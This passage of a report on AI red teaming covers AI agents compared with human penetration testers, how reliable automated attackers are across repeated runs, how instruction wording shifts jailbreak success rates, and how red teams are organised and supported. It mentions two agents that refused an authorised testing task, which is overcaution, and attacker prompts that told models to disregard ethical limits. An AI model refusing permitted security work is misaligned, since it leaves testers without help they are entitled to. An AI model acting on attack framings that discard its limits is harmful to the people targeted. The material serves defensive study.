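The better version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals. GPT-5 scored well in one agent and poorly in another, so the software around a model can matter as much as the model. Two other agents found nothing because they refused the task.

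People and software missed different things. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take over a set of Windows machines through a page designed for a mouse and screen. ARTEMIS handled such pages badly, reported some minor faults on the same machines and moved on. Six professionals broke into a server through its modern web page, but none got into an older server with the same flaw, because their browsers refused to open its outdated page. ARTEMIS got into the older server because it worked by typed commands and didn't need a browser.

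Lin and colleagues then gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws that people had found and it had missed. With enough help, it found each at least once. It could carry out the attacks but had not noticed the openings, which gives some support for having people choose where software should look. Adding more people also helped. The professionals found 49 different flaws between them, and most of these flaws were each found by only one or two people.

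ARTEMIS cost less to run than a professional cost to hire for the same amount of time. The better version cost $59 an hour and the GPT-5 version about $18, so the $2,000 paid to one professional would have bought three ten-hour runs of the better version. These prices exclude the researcher who watched the agents throughout, ready to stop them. Tests on a live network need that supervision, which could easily cost more than the computing.

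Ten people on one network is a small sample. The best professional had explored the public part of the network before the timed test began, and the university's IT staff knew about the test and allowed some actions they would normally have blocked. Models have improved greatly since then, including at using graphical interfaces, so the software would probably do better against people if the experiment were repeated today.

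### The same break-in, 100 times

An agent may also do well on one run and badly on the next. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, ran four models 100 times each, with the same instructions, against a server deliberately set up with three services that had known flaws. Each run allowed up to 25 steps, and a program recorded which services the model had broken into.

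Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite broke into all three services in 85 runs, Claude Sonnet 4 in 61, GPT-4o-mini in 56 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder in 25. Qwen failed in 52 runs because it reported too early that it had finished, while GPT-4o-mini failed in 23 because it ran out of steps. All 39 of Claude's failures happened when Anthropic's service was overloaded. Erdem first recorded these interruptions as safety refusals, then corrected the mistake after rechecking the logs.

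Erdem notes that earlier researchers typically ran each model one to ten times. If Qwen's runs are independent, the chance of at least one complete success is 58 per cent in three runs and 94 per cent in ten. A company that runs an automated test once and finds nothing has therefore learned little.

However, more runs of the same model don't always help. Qwen took a particular useful follow-up step in 57 of its runs and GPT-4o-mini took it in 49, but Claude and Gemini never took it in 200 runs between them. The difference may come from the models themselves or from Erdem's software, which let some of them retain more of their earlier work. Either way, running a different model would have been more useful than running Gemini another hundred times.

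Erdem had no human testers for comparison. The models were small or already old, the server was easy to break into, and the instructions listed the stages of the attack. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to what current agents can do against a well-defended company, but good evidence that anyone comparing people with software should run the software many times.

### How instructions change the result

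Automated attackers also need someone to write their instructions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated, and found 13 ways in which they differed, mostly in what the testers were told. The instructions ranged from one sentence to more than 500 words. Some never explained what counted as harm, while others set out categories with criteria for each.

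In an experiment published in November 2026, the researchers then kept the attacker the same and varied its instructions. They used five real sets of instructions, written for human testers by Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and loss of control over one's own decisions), each at three levels of detail, from a broad category down to one particular harm, which produced 45 versions. The attacking model, GLM-4.7-Flash, wrote 100 prompts from each version and tried them on five target models, making 22,500 attacks.

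Some replies were unusable, which left 20,812. A judge model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored them from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success.

| Feature of the instructions | Version | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Detail about the harm | Broad category | 18.3% |
| | Narrower category | 16.1% |
| | One particular harm | 17.3% |
| Length | Short | 18.0% |
| | Medium | 14.9% |
| | Long | 19.2% |
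| Worked examples | Included | 21.7% |
| | Left out | 14.4% |
| Definition of harm | Included | 15.1% |
| | Left out | 18.7% |

The effect of describing a harm more specifically depended on the kind of harm. For psychological harm, the success rate was 20.7 per cent with a broad category, 16.0 with a narrower one and 22.7 with a particular harm. For physical harm, it fell steadily from 14.6 to 12.5 per cent as the description became more specific. Feffer and colleagues think that naming a notorious danger can make a well-guarded model refuse, while a vaguer request may succeed.

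They suggest that short instructions let the attacking model use what it learned in training and long ones give it plenty of material, whereas medium ones restrict it without helping much. Examples may help because the model can copy them, and definitions may hinder because they cue the model or its target to follow the rules. These explanations are plausible but untested. The evidence on examples and definitions is weaker than that on detail, because rewriting didn't add or remove them. Two of the differences in the table therefore rest on only five original documents, which differ in many other ways.

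Even if the success rate is lower, a team should keep its definition of harm, because the scores would be hard to interpret without one.

The kind of harm mattered almost as much as the target model. Changing the target typically changed the odds of success by a factor of 1.31, and changing the harm changed them by 1.24. A company could therefore make a product look safer by rewording the instructions, without changing the product. Feffer and colleagues want anyone who publishes a success rate to publish the instructions too, or at least describe them if the full text would help attackers. The main patterns held when they repeated the experiment with a more capable commercial model, first as the attacker and then as the target.

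Automated results depend on which harms a person names in the instructions. If the instructions don't mention grieving customers, even 22,500 attacks are unlikely to involve one. Instructions can also distort comparisons between people and software. In the exercises Feffer and colleagues reviewed, instructions for software often told it to disregard ethical limits, while instructions for people often listed things they must not do. If software finds more failures, some of its advantage may come from having permission to look for them. The experiment had no human participants, so it can't show whether people are as sensitive to wording as GLM-4.7-Flash.

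### An experiment that would settle the question

A better experiment would have people and software test the same product on the same budget. The product could be the airline's assistant, running on a copy of the booking system with invented passengers. One group of teams would consist only of people, another would use only software once an operator had set it up, and a third would combine the two. Half the teams in each group would look for security flaws, such as leaked bookings and unauthorised refunds, and the other half would look for harm to ordinary users, including people who are grieving, confused or in a hurry.

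All teams with the same task would get the same written instructions and a budget of, say, $5,000 to cover wages, computing, programming time, supervision of the agents and checking of false alarms. Because people and software both vary so much, each group would need perhaps ten teams per task. That makes 60 teams and $300,000, the same as the prize money in Gray Swan's relaunched contest. The software should be current, and the human testers should include people who know the subject, such as bereavement counsellors for the harm task.

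A panel of security engineers and specialists in the harms being tested would then judge the findings without knowing which team had made them. The panel would reproduce each failure, discard false alarms and merge findings that the same repair would fix, so 63 versions of one attack would count once. It would rate the severity of the remaining findings separately for security and harm, then count the serious problems each team had found.

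The overlap between groups would be as informative as the totals. Suppose the human teams found 12 serious problems, the software teams found 15, and six of these were the same. Together they would have found 21 different problems. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping by multiplying the two totals and dividing by the overlap. The same calculation here gives 12 × 15 ÷ 6 = 30 problems in all, so about nine would remain undiscovered. The method assumes the two searches are independent. If both groups tended to find the same easy problems, the true number would be higher.

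The organisers could also plant some faults, such as an out-of-date refund policy, to see which groups miss them. They should report these results separately, because planted faults include only what the organisers thought of.

If the software teams found nearly all the serious problems in both tasks, a company could reasonably have its human testers spend most of their time writing instructions and checking results. If they did so only in the security task, the company could automate much of its security testing and keep clinicians, counsellors and native speakers testing for harm by hand. The mixture that Mulla and colleagues recommend would be justified only if the combined teams found more than either the human or the software teams for the same $5,000.

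## Whether the red team has the people and authority to get problems fixed

A red team's findings make a product safer only if someone fixes the problems. That depends on how early the team sees the product, whether managers will accept bad news, and whether the testers are well enough to keep looking. Organisation charts don't show these conditions, and outsiders rarely see them because, as Alvarado Garcia and colleagues point out, companies do much of their red teaming in confidential settings. Most of the evidence therefore comes from asking the people who do the work.

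### Seventeen interviews in China

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who red-team generative AI or work closely with those who do. They used the first two interviews to refine their questions, so some of their counts are out of 15.

| Role | People |
|---|---|
| Red teamer inside a company | 5 |
| University researcher | 5 |
| Engineer who also does red teaming | 3 |
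| Red teamer at an outside contractor | 2 |
| Product manager with red-team duties | 1 |
| Outside expert on a government system | 1 |

Thirteen participants gave the size of their red team. The teams ranged from four to 50 people, and ten had no more than ten members. The defending teams were usually larger and more senior. On one government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers, and another participant's red team consisted of four part-time interns. In several organisations the same people attacked the system and proposed the repairs, so there was little real separation between red and blue teams.

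### Pressure to let the defenders win

Eleven participants described testing that began only after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before release. Fixing a deep flaw at that point requires expensive rework and delays the launch. A contractor recalled that on the fifth day of one exercise, his boss hinted that the red team should let the blue team win because this would save a lot of trouble later.

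The other contractor had tested a weather-forecasting system. His team got in through a back door, paused the sensors that fed the system, and made it produce false disaster warnings. Managers at first thought the warnings might make good social-media promotion. Once they understood what the attack meant, they were furious and ordered the team to stop. The weakness was in the system's architecture, and the defenders had no way to fix it.

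This exercise combined security testing with harm testing. The testers broke into a system and then showed how the break-in could mislead the public. The first contractor's company had surveyed users and found that elderly people who received one false warning were unlikely to trust the technology again. Supporters of a joint team want testers to connect security flaws to harm in this way, but doing so achieved little here because the managers could end the test.

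Both accounts of pressure to let the defenders win come from contractors, who may be easier to pressure than employees. The closest account from inside a company is milder. An engineer who tested an app for trying on clothes and make-up said early results didn't meet Apple's App Store standard, which put everyone under pressure. Her colleagues joked that the product director and the red team were always on opposite sides, but she didn't say anyone had told her to be more lenient. Ren and colleagues also heard only the testers' side of the weather case, and a manager might have had a good reason to stop people from pausing weather sensors.

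Pressure from launch dates also exists outside China. Deng and colleagues observe that red teaming in industry competes for time and attention within product release cycles.

### How a team comes to look in too few places

Some of the participants' organisations aimed only to satisfy the regulator. The expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor public opinion. His job was to write prompts and check whether the chatbot repeated any of the terms. At a social-media company, four colleagues divided up a similar list, and their meetings covered only the words each had to watch.

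A list like this can catch a forbidden slogan, but not a chatbot reply that encourages a widower to stop seeing his friends, because every word of that reply may be harmless on its own. Like the instructions that Feffer and colleagues varied, the list limits which harms testers can find in an exercise.

A red teamer at an e-commerce company said her employer aimed to be the second least compliant company in its industry. She explained that regulators were unlikely to single it out while others were worse, and that being the safest company would spoil the customer's experience. This is one employee's account of one company, but it shows how a firm could run a red team, pass its inspections and still leave most harms untested.

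Familiarity also narrowed the search for faults. A university researcher said that red teamers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for faults suggested by the training, which the model is already defended against. The expert on the government chatbot said his manager told him to use his imagination and avoid attacks already documented online, assuming the engineers would have fixed those. That assumption is risky, since Google has released models with a known training-data flaw.

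Ren and colleagues recommend involving red teamers from the start of development. This advice is sound but conflicts with their finding about familiarity, because a tester who has attended every design meeting will share many of the designers' assumptions. They also suggest involving people from outside the organisation, which would help. A company could keep one tester with a product throughout and, shortly before launch, bring in another who has never seen it.

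Bringing in subject-matter experts doesn't guarantee that tests will reflect how customers behave. Psychologists who advised on an AI therapy product supplied standard questionnaires, but users grew impatient or anxious answering such long ones in software, and the company had to shorten them. Few of the red teamers had any contact with users. When Ren and colleagues asked whom they were protecting, the answers were vague, ranging from teenagers in general to "only consumers" on one shopping platform.

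Eleven of the 15 participants had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on the existing ones, which they called inaccurate, weak or unsuited to their needs. One contractor did use ChatGPT to rewrite scraped misinformation into many convincing versions, and his small team then began to lead its exercises against the defenders. The study appeared in November 2025, before OpenAI announced GPT-Red, so the complaints about performance are probably out of date. The complaint about suitability may still hold, because a better attack tool doesn't help someone whose manager wants a keyword list checked.

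### What the interviews mean for combined teams

The participants were between 19 and 35 years old, only two were women, and more than half had less than a year's experience of red teaming. Five worked in universities, where findings don't threaten a product launch. Ren and colleagues recruited some participants through other participants, which tends to bring in people with similar jobs and opinions. The participants described their own work, and nobody checked their accounts against records of what the teams had found or what developers had fixed.

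Late testing, small teams, pressure from managers and excessive familiarity could affect any red team, whatever it tests for. The keyword lists are a problem for harm testing in particular, because testers don't look for banned words to decide whether a break-in succeeded.

The participants disagreed about what their job was, which is the finding most relevant to a combined team. The contractors described imitating hackers to find flaws in networks and systems. An employee of a technology company said he tested how both systems and users reacted, and the expert on the government chatbot compared himself to a content moderator. People with such different ideas could work together and still run separate tests, so a combined team would need a written statement of what it is looking for.

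The cases Ren and colleagues describe show that managers can make a capable team ineffective, whether the teams are combined or separate. If an organisation merges its teams but still lets the product director stop a test, it has fixed little of what went wrong in the weather case. Ren and colleagues didn't compare combined teams with separate ones, however, so they can't show that authority matters more than structure.

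### The strain of the work, and who gets it

Companies also lose findings when testers burn out or leave. Most of the employers that Ren and colleagues heard about offered no formal psychological support. One contractor said staff had to take responsibility for their own mental health, and others relied on colleagues or put up with the distress. Pictures and video were the worst, especially when the job was to spend hours labelling violent or pornographic images to train a filter.

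The red teamer at the e-commerce company said that men originally did most of the testing for AI-generated pornography. Some said it was affecting their lives, including their sex lives, and moved to other work or left. Managers considered women more stable and less likely to quit, and eventually assigned all of this testing to them. This is one woman's account, but any manager can check for the same pattern by looking at who reviewed the worst material over the past year.

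Red teaming may be harder on people than ordinary moderation because the tester helps to create the disturbing material. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue that someone who plays a white supremacist to see whether a model will write propaganda faces a different strain from someone who reads the propaganda afterwards. They cite a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a computer-generated learner. The participants showed physical signs of stress even though they knew she wasn't real, and even when she communicated only by text. The paper also cites interviews in which red teamers said they felt worse about themselves as they got better at the job.

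*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) measured the strain directly. The study recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean regional universities, whom employers and others often regard as inferior to people from universities in Seoul. Each participant spent 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot insult people like them, and 52 of their 82 attacks succeeded.

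Distress and negative mood rose by amounts psychologists would call large. Participants also became more conscious of the stigma and thought less of their group, though their personal self-esteem didn't change significantly. Five of the 20 reacted badly enough that the researchers recommended follow-up support. One of them reported a pounding heart and had begun to accept the insults passively. Yet 14 said 45 minutes was too short and were disappointed to stop, and some valued the chance to protect others from the same treatment.

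The people who know a prejudice best are therefore useful testers, but they may also find the work the most distressing. The experiment had no comparison group of people the prejudice doesn't target, so we can't tell how much of the distress came from being a target. It also covered only one session, while an employee may do this work every week.

Evidence on long exposure comes mainly from content moderators. For *I've Seen Enough* (2025), Gauthier, Ali and colleagues surveyed 166 moderators in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines, and followed a smaller American sample that included data labellers and technical-support staff for comparison. In both samples, about 26 per cent of moderators scored above the threshold for probable post-traumatic stress disorder, and 42 to 49 per cent scored above the threshold for depression. The American percentages appear to come from only 19 moderators,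 so they are rough.

Moderators who thought their employer took wellbeing less seriously were more depressed. Gauthier and colleagues conclude that the organisation affects the risk, as well as the amount of disturbing material, and they extend their concern to AI red teaming by analogy. The link could partly run the other way, since a depressed person may judge an employer more harshly.

### Which protections have evidence behind them

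Pendse and colleagues suggest protecting red teamers with practices from other professions. Actors have routines for stepping out of a role, so a red teamer could use a separate account and chat program for playing villains, then talk the session over with colleagues. Managers of social workers vary the cases each person handles, and a red-team leader could vary assignments in the same way. Newsrooms have appointed staff to notice distress and direct people to help. Pendse and colleagues also want counselling to be independent of the employer, because moderators often fear that a counsellor will report what they say.

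These are proposals, and one of the techniques they include has since failed a test. Guides for journalists recommend imagining a sheet of bulletproof glass in front of a distressing picture. McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues (2026), in *No Evidence of Protection*, had 202 online workers judge 32 images, half of which clearly broke a platform's rules, for instance by showing a dead body. About half the workers received instructions and reminders to imagine the glass. They had just as many intrusive thoughts as the others and felt no less anxious.

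The other protections that the same paper reviews have a poor record. Meta lets moderators blur pictures or turn them grey, but a recent independent experiment found that this didn't reduce the harm. Zhang and colleagues had suggested similar tools for red teams, but a company should test them on its own staff before depending on them. Pictures of baby animals during breaks made experienced moderators more distressed, perhaps because the pictures called for sympathy that the moderators had already used up.

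Results for training and counselling are harder to interpret. TaskUs, which employs content moderators, tracked 311 of them for 18 months while they took part in its own resilience programme. Their stress and burnout scores stayed stable, and TaskUs considers this proof that the programme works. But everyone it tracked had the training, so the scores might have been just as stable without it. Those who coped worst may also have left. At another employer, according to *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, most moderators said that having a wellbeing service made them feel valued, and almost half thought it had improved their mental health. However, the study's measure of distress didn't show a benefit.

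| Protection | People studied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Imagining bulletproof glass | 202 online workers | No benefit |
| Blurred or grey images | People in a simulated moderation task | No clear benefit |
| Pleasant animal pictures in breaks | Experienced moderators | More distress |
| Resilience training for three months | Moderators | Burnout unchanged, resilience slightly lower |
| Resilience training for 18 months | 311 moderators at TaskUs | Stable scores, no comparison group |
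| A specialised wellbeing service | Moderators at one company | Most felt valued, no measured fall in distress |

None of these studies tested rotation or the right to refuse an assignment, though some red-teaming exercises offer similar choices. *Going PLACES* (2026), a project in which students tested image generators, let participants drop out at any time and advised them to take frequent breaks and work in short sessions. Kim and colleagues screened out seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, had trained observers watch each session, and paid people in full if they stopped early, which one participant did. They also provided a breathing exercise but measured distress before it, so their results can't show whether it helped.

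A right to refuse is worth having even without a trial to show that it helps, because nobody should have to look at child abuse or torture to keep a job in software testing. But there also needs to be a rule about who gets the refused work. When men at the e-commerce company objected, managers gave the same images to women, who may have felt less able to object. A team leader could limit the hours anyone spends on such material and drop some tests when too few people are willing to do them.

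Pendse and colleagues cite a survey in which moderators who talked to their co-workers were less distressed, while those who used mental-health services were not. People may seek counselling because they are already unwell, so this doesn't show that counselling fails. It does suggest that confidentiality agreements should let testers discuss how the work affects them, even if they can't discuss what they found. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) points out that volunteers are in a weaker position because they get only the support that organisers choose to provide.

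### What European and American rules ask for

Official documents cover evaluators' skills and resources more than their health. The most detailed is the safety and security chapter of the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The chapter applies to providers of the most capable general-purpose models and concerns large-scale dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

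Under the code, evaluation teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the danger they are testing for. The code suggests qualifications such as a doctorate or three years' relevant work. Teams should get suitable access to the model, enough computing power and engineering help, and enough time. The code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations, whereas the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed typically lasted between 30 minutes and two weeks. Companies must also use qualified independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched and found nobody suitable.

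The code partly addresses the problem in the weather case. Under the code, companies should give the staff who assess these dangers enough independence to reach an unbiased view, let them challenge decisions, and protect them from retaliation. The AI Act's duties for such models began to apply in August 2025, and the Act gave the European Commission power to enforce them from 2 August 2026. A rule on independence is harder to enforce than one on working days, because managers can influence staff through hints that leave no record.

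American federal guidance covers more products in less detail. The National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) applies to AI of any kind, including an airline's assistant. It recommends that assessments involve independent assessors or internal experts who weren't the system's front-line developers. The institute's *Generative AI Profile* (2024) adds that red teams should know the subject and the social setting in which people will use the product. Neither document specifies how much time or access a team should have.

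California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, deals more directly with authority. It protects employees who assess the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a catastrophic danger. The largest developers must provide an anonymous channel for such reports and share them with their officers and directors at least every quarter. But the law, like the European code, concerns catastrophes, so it would not help a tester who finds that a chatbot misleads bereaved customers.

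### Five powers a red team might hold

Each organisation can decide how much authority to give its testers. The table lists five powers, each with an example or the closest equivalent.

| Power | Published example | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Early access | Amazon's responsible-AI group repeatedly tested early versions of its Nova 2 models | No comparison with late testing, but Ren and colleagues show how late testing can fail |
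| A direct line to executives | A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's complete report | None yet, as the work starts in December 2026 |
| A right to delay release | NVIDIA postpones a release if a model does badly in testing | None published, and NVIDIA doesn't say that the red team decides |
| Tracked fixes | Microsoft rates findings on a common severity scale and passes them to product teams | No published share of findings repaired |
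| Retesting | Microsoft's RAMPART tool lets developers rerun old attacks | It can show whether a known attack still works, but not whether a new one would |

A direct line is useful only if it reaches someone who doesn't depend on the launch. The managers of the weather system stopped the test when they learned what the red team had found. A board committee has less reason to stop a test, but it may meet too rarely to help with a product due out within days.

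The right to delay a release is the strongest of these powers and the hardest to grant. A red team that could stop any product might block too many, since its members would be blamed for a disaster but lose nothing from a late launch. It would also have to defend every severity rating against colleagues with money at stake. Under a more modest rule, the product director could overrule the red team and launch with a serious fault, but only after signing a statement that describes the fault and accepts the risk. A copy would go to someone senior who isn't responsible for the product.

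It would take the airline little work to record, for each finding, who must repair it, by what date, and whether the attack or the innocent question still produces the failure afterwards. Suppose its red team reports 40 serious problems with the assistant. The developers say they have repaired 30, a director has accepted the risk of six, and four are still open. If three of the 30 repairs fail when the team retests them, the airline has repaired 27 of the 40, or about 68 per cent, instead of the 75 per cent the developers reported.

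The repair rate should cover both security flaws and harmful answers but show them separately, since a high overall rate could hide that developers fix leaks and ignore bad advice. Managers shouldn't reward testers for a high rate, or the testers will report problems that are easy to repair. Microsoft and Google have published how many operations or exercises they ran in 2025, but customers would learn more from a repair rate.

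A company could also use such records to measure the effect of reorganising its testers. If it merged its security and harm testers in January, it could compare how many serious faults developers had fixed by launch in the year before and the year after. It could then keep the same structure, give the red team earlier access or a signed-risk rule, and see whether that changed the number more.
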